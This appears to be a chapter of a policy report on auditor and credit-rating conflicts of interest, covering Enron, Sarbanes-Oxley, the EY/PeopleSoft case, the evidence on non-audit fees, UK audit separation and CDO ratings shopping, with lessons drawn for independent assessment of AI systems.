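A fraud like PIP's would be easy to commit with software. The stadium company could show the notified body a carefully tested model and later sell a cheaper one that makes more mistakes on darker faces. The company would have to report the change, just as PIP had to use the approved gel. A notified body could detect the switch by taking a digital fingerprint of the model it assessed and comparing it, without warning, with that of the model running at a stadium. Annex VII allows such a check but does not require it.

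## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the rules on auditor independence

Companies that sell shares to the public must pay an outside auditor to check their accounts. For decades the large auditing firms also sold those companies tax advice, consulting and computer systems. The United States restricted the practice in 2002, after the energy trader Enron collapsed and it emerged that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been paid to advise on some of the deals involved. The dispute over these restrictions has produced a body of research, still lacking in AI assurance, on whether assessors do worse work when they also sell other services to the same client.

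### What Andersen sold to Enron

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, which means checking a company's controls on behalf of its own managers. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit". Most of Enron's directors saw the arrangement as an advantage because Andersen knew the business from day to day and could help design complicated transactions from the start.

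Some of those transactions involved entities called Raptors, which Enron used to hide losses on its investments. To take invented figures, suppose Enron owned $100 million of shares in a start-up, and a Raptor agreed to cover any fall in their value. If the shares fell to $40 million, Enron could record a $60 million claim on the Raptor and report no loss. But the Raptor relied on Enron's own stock to pay, so it could not pay if Enron's share price fell too far. The Raptors' outside investor was LJM2, a fund run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. LJM2 had little to lose, because it put $30 million into each Raptor on the promise of $40 million back within six months.

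Andersen charged about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors, and an investigation by Enron's board found that the firm had offered advice at every step. Andersen's auditors then approved accounts that included these deals, so the firm was reviewing its own work.

In February 2001 Andersen's staff met to discuss Fastow's conflicts of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. Fox News (2015) reports that they estimated future fees at up to $100 million a year and decided that they could manage the risk. A month later, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from his oversight role. In the earlier formula, the business at stake (*N*) was very large, and Enron had shown that it would act against a critic (*q*). A senator later asked the head of Enron's audit committee whether he had ever known an auditor to admit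 being too close to management. He replied that such auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

In October 2001 Enron closed the Raptors and recorded a loss of about $710 million. It also cut its stated shareholder equity by $1.2 billion, after Andersen discovered that the accounting method it had recommended for the Raptors broke accounting rules. Enron went bankrupt on 2 December. Its employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, and Andersen's collapse put another 28,000 people out of work, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice and it gave up its licences. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then rivals had taken over most of Andersen's business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

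In a statement reproduced by Accountancy Age (*Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, 2002), Andersen blamed Enron's "poor and very risky business decisions" and said that it had kept the audit committee fully informed. But Enron's directors told the Senate that they had never heard of Andersen's concerns. The Senate investigators criticised both Andersen and the directors, and found that the directors had ignored more than a dozen warning signs.

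It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the consulting, because an auditor that sold Enron nothing else would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to protect. Limiting revenue from any one client to 10 or 15 per cent, as is common in other fields, would not have helped either, since Enron supplied less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion. The partners in Houston who worked for Enron depended on it far more than the firm did.

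### The safeguards in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, set out the detailed rules in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. The SEC based these rules on three principles: auditors must not act as the client's managers, audit their own work or serve as the client's advocate.

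The Act bans auditors from selling these services to a listed company while they audit it:

- bookkeeping;
- designing and installing financial information systems;
- appraisals, valuations and opinions on whether a price is fair;
- actuarial work;
- internal auditing;
- management functions and human resources;
- broking, investment advice and investment banking;
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit.

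The regulator can add others. The SEC had already restricted many of these services in November 2000, with exceptions. It had at first favoured outright bans but compromised with some of the largest accounting firms, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's New Rules on Auditor Independence*.

The ban on auditors setting up financial information systems for their audit clients is the closest match to AI deployment. It covers hardware and software that collect the data behind the accounts or generate information significant to them. One of the SEC's reasons for the ban was the self-review threat, meaning that auditors would be checking their own work.

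A firm that audits a retailer may not install an AI agent that reads the retailer's invoices and enters them in the accounts. It may install a tool that plans the retailer's delivery routes if the audit committee approves. It may also warn the retailer that another supplier's invoice agent doesn't check for duplicates, since auditors may evaluate a system's controls and recommend improvements, but it may not build the missing check. The ban protects only the audit of the accounts, so it does not cover the Big Four's opinions on AI that they install for companies they do not audit.

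The audit committee, a group of directors, must approve in advance every permitted service that the auditor sells to the company. The Act also gives the committee, instead of the managers, the power to hire the auditor and set its fee, and requires committee members to be independent of the company. Managers therefore no longer choose the auditor, though the company still pays it. How well this works depends on the committee. Enron's audit committee had reviewed Andersen's independence every year without finding a problem, and its chairman, who had held the post for more than ten years, rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings.

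Partner rotation is meant to stop audit partners from becoming too familiar with a client. The lead partner on an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years, and other audit partners after seven. The firm can stay indefinitely, so its reasons for wanting to keep the client remain when a new partner takes over.

A cooling-off period stops a company from hiring its own auditor's staff straight into senior financial posts. The Act sets it at one year, but the SEC counts in audit cycles, which can make the wait much longer. In the SEC's example, if an accountant who last worked on a company's audit on 24 March 2003 takes such a post there before 11 March 2005, the audit firm loses its independence. The rule exempts most people who spent ten hours or less on the audit. The SEC also added its own rule that an audit firm loses its independence if it pays an audit partner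 for selling other services to the audited company.

American accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another, so the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check compliance with these rules. The SEC supervises the board, which gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed audit clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select particular audits and review the evidence. In 39 per cent of the audits they examined in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. The inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a badly supported opinion may still be correct.

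Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that did not let the PCAOB inspect them. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the auditors could not choose whether their governments allowed inspections.

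Audit firms also must not know in advance which of their audits will be inspected. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the firm revised its paperwork on some of them. KPMG had hired people from the PCAOB, which the cooling-off rule did not prevent because it concerns auditors who join clients.

### The auditor that sold its client's software

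The best-documented case of an auditor with a commercial stake in its client's technology is that of Ernst & Young (now EY) and PeopleSoft, which sold payroll, personnel and accounting software to large organisations. Ernst & Young audited PeopleSoft's accounts for 1994 to 1999 while its consultants installed PeopleSoft's software for other companies. The figures below come from the 2004 ruling in the SEC case *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP*.

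| Year | Fee for auditing PeopleSoft | Revenue from installing PeopleSoft's software |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $205,000 | $10 million |
| 1996 | $155,000 | $40 million |
| 1997 | $240,000 | $75 million |
| 1998 | $372,000 | $150 million |
| 1999 | $578,000 | $150 million |

The installation revenue came from PeopleSoft's customers. Anyone who looked up what PeopleSoft paid its auditor would have seen only modest sums.

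Brenda Murray, the SEC's chief administrative law judge, examined two business relationships. One concerned a program Ernst & Young's tax department had written for managing employees posted abroad. In 1994 the firm licensed PeopleSoft's development tools to build a version that ran inside PeopleSoft's personnel software. Ernst & Young agreed to pay PeopleSoft 15 per cent of each licence fee and 30 per cent of each renewal, with a minimum of $300,000. PeopleSoft had a say in the price and quality, and brochures carried both companies' logos.

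The product sold poorly, with only three licences granted. Ernst & Young argued that it was simply PeopleSoft's customer. The SEC lets auditors buy a client's goods in the normal course of business, since otherwise a grocery chain's auditor could not buy bread there. Murray answered that the firm had built PeopleSoft's tools into a product and passed them on, rather than consuming them itself. Both companies gained from each sale, so she treated the program as a joint product. Under the SEC's policy, it did not matter that the sums were small.

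The installation work was a closer question. Murray accepted that a consultant needs a licence and some contact with the software's maker, and the SEC had said in 1989 that it would not normally object if the customer signed separate contracts with each company. Installing an audit client's software was therefore not a violation in itself. Ernst & Young went too far in the way it won the work:

- It exchanged confidential customer information and sales reports with PeopleSoft.
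- Salespeople from both companies met to choose which hospitals and other health-care customers to pursue.
- A PeopleSoft manager was the only outsider at a two-day session on the consultants' business plan, whose materials described the companies as "joined at the hip".
- PeopleSoft sent a customer a letter endorsing Ernst & Young, which an Ernst & Young manager had drafted. The firm won the contract and earned $11.6 million.

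Ernst & Young's internal safeguards had hardly any effect. An unofficial list of prohibited activities, including joint marketing and calling the firm PeopleSoft's "partner", circulated among its consultants, but they did many of them anyway. The firm's chief expert on independence approved the software licence after two or three phone calls of about 20 minutes each, without reading the contract. The partner who led the audits and certified that the firm was independent learned of the royalties only in April 1999. Otherwise the firm relied on its staff to ask for advice when they saw a problem, a system that Murray called "a sham".

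Murray asked whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would expect the auditor to be objective. Ernst & Young's experts replied that such alliances were normal in the software industry and that no investor had complained. Murray held that an auditor has to meet a stricter standard than other software installers, and that investors could not have complained about things recorded mostly in internal documents. She did not find that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong, but under the SEC's rules a properly performed audit does not prove that the auditor was independent.

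Murray ordered Ernst & Young to pay back its audit fees of $1,686,500 with interest, to stop violating the rules and to hire an outside consultant to help fix its procedures. She also barred it for six months from accepting new audit clients registered with the SEC. Carlino reports in *E&Y won't challenge client ban* that the firm said it was "surprised and disappointed by the harsh sanctions" but did not appeal.

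The repayment came to 0.4 per cent of the installation revenue in the table. The suspension and bad publicity probably hurt Ernst & Young more. Still, the firm had promised to obey the same rules in a 1995 court settlement, and that had not deterred it from breaking them. It sold its consulting business in 2000, before the ruling, partly because of concerns about auditor independence.

For AI, the most useful part of the case may be who paid whom. A consultancy that promotes one developer's model earns its installation fees from the companies that adopt the model. If the consultancy also assessed the developer, a limit on fees from the developer would leave most of its earnings from the model unrestricted.

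### Do other services make audits worse?

The PeopleSoft case shows that an auditor can lose the appearance of independence even when the accounts have no known errors. Researchers have studied whether conflicts of interest also make audits worse. They cannot observe an auditor's thinking, so they look for evidence of it in published accounts and audit opinions.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) examined 3,074 filings from early 2001, when American companies had just begun to disclose what they paid their auditors. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to report profits that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates and that the company's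 circumstances do not explain. A company can raise this year's profit through such estimates, for instance by assuming that nearly all its customers will pay their bills.

The result did not hold up well. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) studied fees from the same period but adjusted more fully for each company's performance, since fast-growing or troubled companies have unusual accruals regardless of what they pay their auditors. They found no systematic evidence that auditors gave way to clients who bought more services.

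Accruals are an indirect measure, because managers choose them. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined auditors' own decisions about whether to warn in the audit report that a company may not survive the next year. Such a warning can frighten lenders and infuriate the client. The study found no link between non-audit fees and the auditor's willingness to give a warning among 1,158 financially distressed companies.

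Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz's *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004) is the study that bears most directly on installation work. It compared companies that had to correct their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. If auditors overlook errors in systems their own firms installed, companies that bought such systems should have had more corrections. The study found no significant increase for systems work or internal auditing, both of which Congress had just barred auditors from selling to companies they audit. It did find more corrections among companies that bought other services, which the data did not describe in detail.

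These results weaken the claim that a typical auditor goes easy on a client because it also sells that client consulting. They do not rule out a few very bad cases, and even one case like Enron matters a great deal. Serious errors can also stay hidden, because a company may never correct an error that its auditor doesn't find.

Current consulting fees may also be the wrong measure of a conflict of interest, because an auditor hoping for a contract has more reason to please the client than one that has already signed it. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) compared the quality of one year's audit with the growth in non-audit fees the following year. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that went on to buy more from their auditors showed more signs of managed earnings in the year before they did so. After the Act, the pattern disappeared. Companies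 with loose accounts may have needed more consulting, but that would not easily explain why the pattern ended when the law changed.

If this finding is right, an assessor that has not yet sold anything to its client may be under as much pressure as one that has. A rule that bars the assessor from selling installations to the client for some years after the assessment would deal with that pressure better than a rule that covers only current contracts.

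### Does consulting improve the audit?

Auditing firms have long argued that selling consulting and auditing together makes audits better, because what the consultants learn helps the auditors. Researchers call this knowledge spillover. A team that has installed a warehouse system knows that returned goods sometimes get counted twice, and can tell the auditors to check for that.

Some evidence supports this argument, mostly for tax advice. Kinney and his colleagues found that companies that bought tax services from their auditors corrected their accounts less often, as one would expect if tax advisers noticed errors and told the auditors. But careful companies may also be more likely to buy tax advice, so the advice may not have caused the difference. Knechel and Sharma (2012) found that, before Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that bought more non-audit services got their audit reports sooner,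 with no sign of lower quality.

The evidence that clients saved money is weaker. Simunic (1984), an early study of American companies, found that those that bought consulting from their auditors paid more for their audits. They should have paid less if shared knowledge made audits cheaper. Perhaps their businesses were more complicated, or perhaps the audit firms kept the savings.

The restatement data show neither the harm Congress feared from auditors installing systems for their audit clients nor the benefit the firms promised. The case for banning that work therefore rests mainly on appearances and the risk of rare disasters. American lawmakers broadly followed the evidence on tax services, intentionally or not, by still letting auditors sell most of them with the audit committee's approval.

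### The EU's fee cap and Britain's separated audit practices

The European Union limits how much non-audit work auditors may do for their audit clients, as well as what kind. Under a 2014 regulation, fees for permitted non-audit services to a listed company, bank or insurer may not exceed 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. The regulation also bans a list of services, including designing and installing financial technology systems, and generally requires companies to change audit firms after ten years, though countries may allow longer. Britain kept the fee cap after it left the EU.

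A cap is easy to check, but it still lets an auditor earn a lot from other services. If Enron's audit fee had averaged $25 million, the cap would have allowed $17.5 million of other services. Andersen would have earned $42.5 million a year instead of $52 million, which would hardly have changed its incentives. In the PeopleSoft case, the cap would not have covered the installation revenue, because PeopleSoft did not pay it.

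Britain has gone further by separating audit from consulting inside the Big Four. The country's competition authority proposed this in 2019, after several large companies had failed. It worried that firms whose main business was not auditing would put the larger profits from other work first. CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), a policy paper on British auditing, describes the principles that the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, set in 2020:

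- An audit board with a majority of independent members oversees the audit practice.
- At least 75 per cent of the practice's revenue comes from audit work.
- The practice publishes its own profit and loss account, and it and the rest of the firm charge each other market prices.
- Neither side persistently subsidises the other, and auditors earn nothing for passing sales to other departments.

The firms keep their shared brands and owners. Tax Research UK's *The Financial Reporting Council refuses to bite the bullet* (2020) objected that separating the practices without splitting the firms "makes no sense at all". The counter-argument is that auditors need tax and valuation specialists, and a full split would move those specialists to another company. The FRC's rules weaken one motive to go easy on clients, since audit partners are no longer directly rewarded for consulting sales. But colleagues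 under the same brand may still complain to a partner who upsets a large client.

The FRC reported in *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) that all four firms had met the 2024 deadline. An FRC director quoted in ICAEW's *Big four firms conclude operational separation transition* said the quality of their audits had improved notably since 2020. Firms and their independent board members told CPIA that separation had helped and had shown auditing to be a viable business, in some cases one that did better than the rest of the firm. These people have reasons to speak well of a system they built or work in, and some of the board members warned against overstating their influence.

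The FRC's inspections are better evidence, though not conclusive. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) found sustained improvement among the largest firms, but inspectors still found problems with ethics and independence. CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026) reports that across all the firms the FRC inspected, 79 per cent of 116 audits needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. During the same years, the firms spent heavily on quality and adopted a new standard for managing it, and the FRC changed how it supervised them. CPIA concedes that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from separation.

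Separation also remains voluntary. The British government had planned a bill to give a new regulator the power to impose it and a reserve power to break up the firms completely, but dropped the bill in January 2026.

### What the rules cost, and what they missed

The clearest drawback of the rules is that companies have to hire more firms, each of which must learn the business. Companies can also run out of candidates. A bank might use one of the Big Four as its auditor, another to run part of its internal auditing and a third to install its accounting system. If it then wanted a new auditor of the same size, only the fourth firm would be free to start at once. CPIA reports that some British companies are frustrated at having to pay another firm for assurance closely related to their audit. It also lists substantial costs for the Big Four, including those of setting up new boards and working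 out what an audit team should pay for an hour of a colleague's tax advice. Smaller firms may be unable to afford full separation.

Strict independence rules can also prohibit harmless relationships. In 2020 the SEC relaxed some of its rules after years of dealing with technical violations that had not necessarily affected anyone's judgement. MFDF's *SEC Updates Auditor Independence Rules* (2020) reports that audit committees had been spending time on these violations. AI assurance is a small field, and only a few firms may be able to test a given kind of system, so a rule that disqualifies too many of them could leave no competent assessor.

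Serious audit failures continued. KPMG had audited the British construction company Carillion for 19 years when it collapsed in January 2018, and the FRC later fined the firm £21 million for those audits. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for a decade. In both cases the main criticism was that the auditors had believed managers without obtaining good enough evidence. A ban on consulting does not correct this lack of scepticism, which long service and the wish to keep a client may worsen.

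In 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small American audit firm with hundreds of listed clients. It found that the firm had failed to follow the PCAOB's standards in audits behind more than 1,500 filings, and that staff had copied the previous year's paperwork and changed the dates. The case was about deficient audits, which clients had kept buying, and did not involve consulting.

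## Credit rating agencies that advised on what they rated

A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, graded from AAA for the safest to D for default. Later events can contradict a rating, whereas an auditor's mistake may never come to light. Many banks, insurers and pension funds face rules based on these grades, so a difference of one step can affect who may buy a bond. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the market. The bond's issuer usually chooses and pays the agency, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, and investors read the ratings free.

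Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies advised banks on building complicated mortgage securities, then rated the results. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 2,000 downgrades of such securities in November 2007 alone. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were to securities rated AAA.

### How a pool of mortgages became AAA bonds

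To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments in layers called tranches. For example, a $100 million pool might have a senior tranche of $81 million, a middle one of $12 million and a bottom one of $7 million. The bottom tranche takes losses first. If defaults cost the pool $10 million, the bottom investors lose all $7 million, the middle investors lose $3 million and the senior investors lose nothing. Even a pool of risky loans can therefore support a fairly safe senior tranche.

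A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) applied the same layering to other debts, including the middle tranches of mortgage securities. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) explains that this allowed new AAA securities to be made from lower-rated ones.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how agencies decided the size of a CDO's AAA tranche. The analyst estimated how likely each asset was to default, how much investors would recover, and how strongly defaults would cluster. A simulation turned these assumptions into a range of possible losses. The analyst then looked for the loss rate *x* at which

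probability (losses exceed *x*) = *D*,

where *D* is the very small chance of default that the agency accepts for AAA. The AAA tranche could be as large as the remaining share of the pool, 1 − *x*.

The clustering assumption, called correlation, matters a great deal. For a large pool of identical loans, a standard model called the Gaussian copula gives the share of loans that default in a one-in-1,000 disaster as

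Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + √*ρ* × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − *ρ*)].

Here *p* is each loan's chance of default, *ρ* is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, investors recover half of each bad loan, and the AAA standard allows a one-in-1,000 chance of loss. The invented $100 million pool then gives these results:

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Loss in the one-in-1,000 case | Largest AAA tranche |
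|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $14 million | $86 million |
| 0.10 | $19 million | $81 million |
| 0.20 | $27 million | $73 million |

Nobody can observe the right correlation directly, and a small change to it moves millions of dollars into or out of the AAA tranche.

A CDO made of middle tranches is even more sensitive. Suppose it holds the middle tranches of 100 pools like the one above, and house prices fall across the country so that every pool loses $20 million. The original senior tranches lose only $1 million each, but every middle tranche becomes worthless, so the CDO loses everything, including its own AAA tranche.

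### How arrangers reached the grade they wanted

A CDO's sales documents typically made the sale conditional on particular ratings, so the bank arranging it had to get them. Griffin and Tang report that arrangers had free access to the agencies' rating software and often knew the probable rating before they asked for one.

Suppose an arranger wants an $84 million AAA tranche and the software allows only $81 million. The arranger can keep swapping loans and rerunning the software until the tranche reaches $84 million. If the model uses only the average credit score, replacing two borrowers who score 660 with one at 580 and one at 740 doesn't change its result, even though the weaker borrower may add more risk than the stronger one removes.

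Arrangers also discussed the assumptions with the agency's analysts over several rounds, and an arranger that disliked the outcome could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. Some agencies recommended changes to the structure. An agency that suggested a larger cushion below the AAA tranche, for example, would later have to judge whether that cushion was large enough.

Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three large agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that qualified as AAA under the agency's own model. The actual share was larger for 84 per cent of the CDOs, and the average difference across all the CDOs was 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest in the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, where an average of 42.6 per cent qualified as AAA under the model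 and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing.

Griffin and Tang found that factors that might justify overruling the model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, did not explain the agency's adjustments. They also found that CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. They kept both findings in the 2012 published version. In their 2009 draft, they also estimated that the AAA tranches would have received BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards.

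The study covers one agency and does not establish why its analysts made the adjustments. They may have wanted to please arrangers, or they may have shared the market's optimism. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. The SEC had examined more than two million emails from the agencies. In one of them, an analyst complained that the model missed half of a deal's risk and said that the agency would rate a deal even if it were "structured by cows".

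At least three incentives could have inflated these ratings. The arranger paid the agency, could shop among agencies for the best grade, and sometimes bought advice or other services from the agency. These problems need different remedies. A ban on advice does not stop arrangers from shopping for ratings, and an agency that investors pay could still rate deals it had advised on.

### What happened when issuers began to pay

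Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Anything that made bonds safer or riskier in general should have affected both agencies' ratings, so changes in Moody's ratings show roughly how S&P's would have changed without the switch.

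When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved its issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Greater optimism about all companies would be a poor explanation for this pattern.

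Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, since S&P may have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors, and interprets the higher ratings as better informed. Perhaps issuers told an agency more once they had hired it. Together, the two studies are good evidence that who pays affects ratings, but they do not settle whether issuer payment made corporate ratings less reliable.

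### Why shopping inflates even honest ratings

Ratings shopping can bias published ratings upward even if no agency lowers its standards. Suppose a bond deserves an A, and three honest agencies, whose errors are independent, each have an equal chance of rating it one step too high, correctly, or one step too low. Each agency is right on average, but the issuer sees all three ratings first and publishes only the best.

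The published rating is too low only if all three agencies are too low, which happens once in 27 times. It is too high if at least one agency is too high:

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70 per cent.

The average error is therefore 19/27 − 1/27, or 2/3 of a step too high. With only two agencies to choose from, it would be 4/9 of a step, so adding a third honest agency makes the published ratings worse. Publishing all three ratings would remove the bias. Investors could also correct for it if they knew how many agencies the issuer had consulted, but the rejected ratings stay private.

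The evidence on mortgage CDOs is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers picked the most lenient agency and didn't disclose the other agencies' ratings. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one. This suggests that agencies adjusted their ratings to match a rival's more generous result, rather than making honest, random errors. Investors would have gained little by demanding a second rating.

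Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that S&P and Moody's gave corporate bonds higher ratings in industries where Fitch grew more, and that those ratings matched bond prices less closely. Many policymakers had hoped that more competition would discipline the large agencies. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

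The ratings also predicted default less well when Fitch's share was high. One of the study's comparisons found that companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade (BBB− or better) when Fitch's share was low, and 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Ordinary ratings shopping probably does not explain this, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch rated. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency guards its reputation to protect its future profits. If competition cuts those profits, the agency has less to lose from an inaccurate rating. In the earlier incentive calculation, this would reduce *L*, the cost of exposure.

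Fitch may have grown in industries that were already becoming harder to rate. Becker and Milbourn checked whether accounting figures had also become worse at predicting default in those industries, and found that they had not. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The harm from competition is therefore disputed, but neither study supports the idea that a new agency will improve the others' ratings while issuers still choose among them.

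### Agencies that sold other services to the companies they rated

Rating agencies sell more than ratings. Moody's took in $2.4 billion from ratings in 2014, and its sister business, Moody's Analytics, took in another $1.1 billion from services for measuring and managing risk. Agencies also sell assessments of how a planned merger or share buyback would affect a company's rating. Fitch began selling these assessments in 2002, a year after its chief executive said it had held back because an agency that has guaranteed a AAA rating finds it harder to change its mind later.

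India offers the closest test of whether such sales affect ratings. In 2010, its securities regulator ordered agencies to disclose which of the companies they rated also paid them for other services. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used the disclosures to study 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015, 473 of which bought other services at some point.

A study compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. If a steelmaker buys a rating and risk-management advice from one agency, and only a rating from another, any real strength of the steelmaker should affect both ratings. On average, the agency with the consulting income rated the company 0.3 notches higher, where a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+. The difference grew with the amount the company paid for consulting.

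The difference in ratings was also larger where a better grade was worth more. Among companies just below an important threshold whose agencies disagreed, the paid agency's rating was about one notch higher. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this result because they selected these companies based on the companies' ratings.

Companies that bought the services were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year than others with the same rating. The average chance of default in the sample was 3.8 per cent. The gap was 12 points among companies below investment grade, but only a few dozen observations there involved paid services, so the true figure could be very different. The paid agency might have learned something good about the steelmaker that its rival did not know, but if that were the usual explanation, companies that bought the services should have defaulted no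 more often than the others.

The median payment was only about 0.52 million rupees a year, or less than $8,000, which seems too little for a large agency to risk its reputation. But, as in auditing, the current fee may understate what is at stake. The previous year's payments also predicted higher ratings, perhaps because they indicated a longer relationship.

The Indian agencies sold their other services through separate subsidiaries and had internal rules, called firewalls, to protect analysts from commercial pressure. Large consultancies often cite this safeguard, but the agencies' ratings still differed. This is a serious problem for Deloitte and other firms whose consulting and assurance businesses are separate companies under one brand.

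Baghai and Becker cannot tell whether the agencies favoured good customers or whether the customers used the advice to learn how to score well on the agencies' models. Either would mislead investors. Their result depends on companies with more than one rating, which made up 19 per cent of the observations. They mention a small American sample in which fees had no clear relation to ratings, though the sample may have been too small to detect one.

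The Indian results look worse for bundling than most of the research on auditors. Baghai and Becker also had the advantage over that research that they could compare two assessors' judgments of the same company at the same time and check later whether it defaulted. However, the agencies mostly weren't rating things they had built. The study is therefore better evidence of the effects of self-interest than of self-review, and a consultancy that assesses AI it installed faces both.

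### The ban on rating one's own advice

In February 2009, the SEC forbade agencies to rate a product if they had recommended how to structure it. The ban, part of Rule 17g-5, also applies if an agency's affiliate gave the advice. According to a law-firm note published by Mondaq (2009), the SEC saw such agencies as "in effect, rating their own work" and concluded that nobody could manage this conflict effectively.

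Advice is hard to distinguish from an explanation of the result. An agency is allowed to tell an arranger that its model supports an AAA tranche of $81 million, but not to recommend replacing a tenth of the loans to reach $84 million. The arranger can still change the loans itself and ask again. A filing in a later SEC case about S&P mentions "feedback emails" in which S&P analysts sent issuers of commercial mortgage securities the size of the required cushion and other figures. The SEC accepted that such information helps arrangers adjust their deals, but thought that withholding it would make ratings more opaque.

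The rest of the rule, as it appears in the 2021 edition of the SEC's regulations, is more permissive. It lists payment by issuers, and payment for other services by clients that have paid for a rating, as conflicts of interest, but allows both if the agency discloses them and has written procedures to manage them. The arrangement that Baghai and Becker studied would therefore remain lawful in the United States, as long as the other services did not include advice on the rated product's structure. The rule does, however, bar an agency from issuing a rating for a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year.

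Another part of the rule tries to make shopping less attractive by requiring an arranger to share whatever it gives the agency it hires with other agencies, on a password-protected website. Concern about shopping prompted the SEC to amend the rule in December 2009, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler. A rival agency can use the data to publish its own rating and expose an inflated one, but a weakness of the rule is that nobody pays the rival for this work. A rival that uses the data for ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them to keep its access the following year.

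In 2014, the SEC also banned agencies from letting sales and marketing influence their ratings and required them to publish more about how their ratings had performed. When an analyst leaves to work for a company whose securities she rated, the agency must check whether the prospect of that job affected the rating.

### Attempts to make agencies liable

Agencies had long defended their ratings as opinions, which made investors' lawsuits difficult to win. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law responding to the crisis, exposed agencies to the same liability as other experts if a bond's registration documents quoted their ratings. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them. New issues of asset-backed bonds stalled, so the SEC let issuers leave the ratings out of the documents. This suggests that an assessor can refuse to accept liability if the market depends on it.

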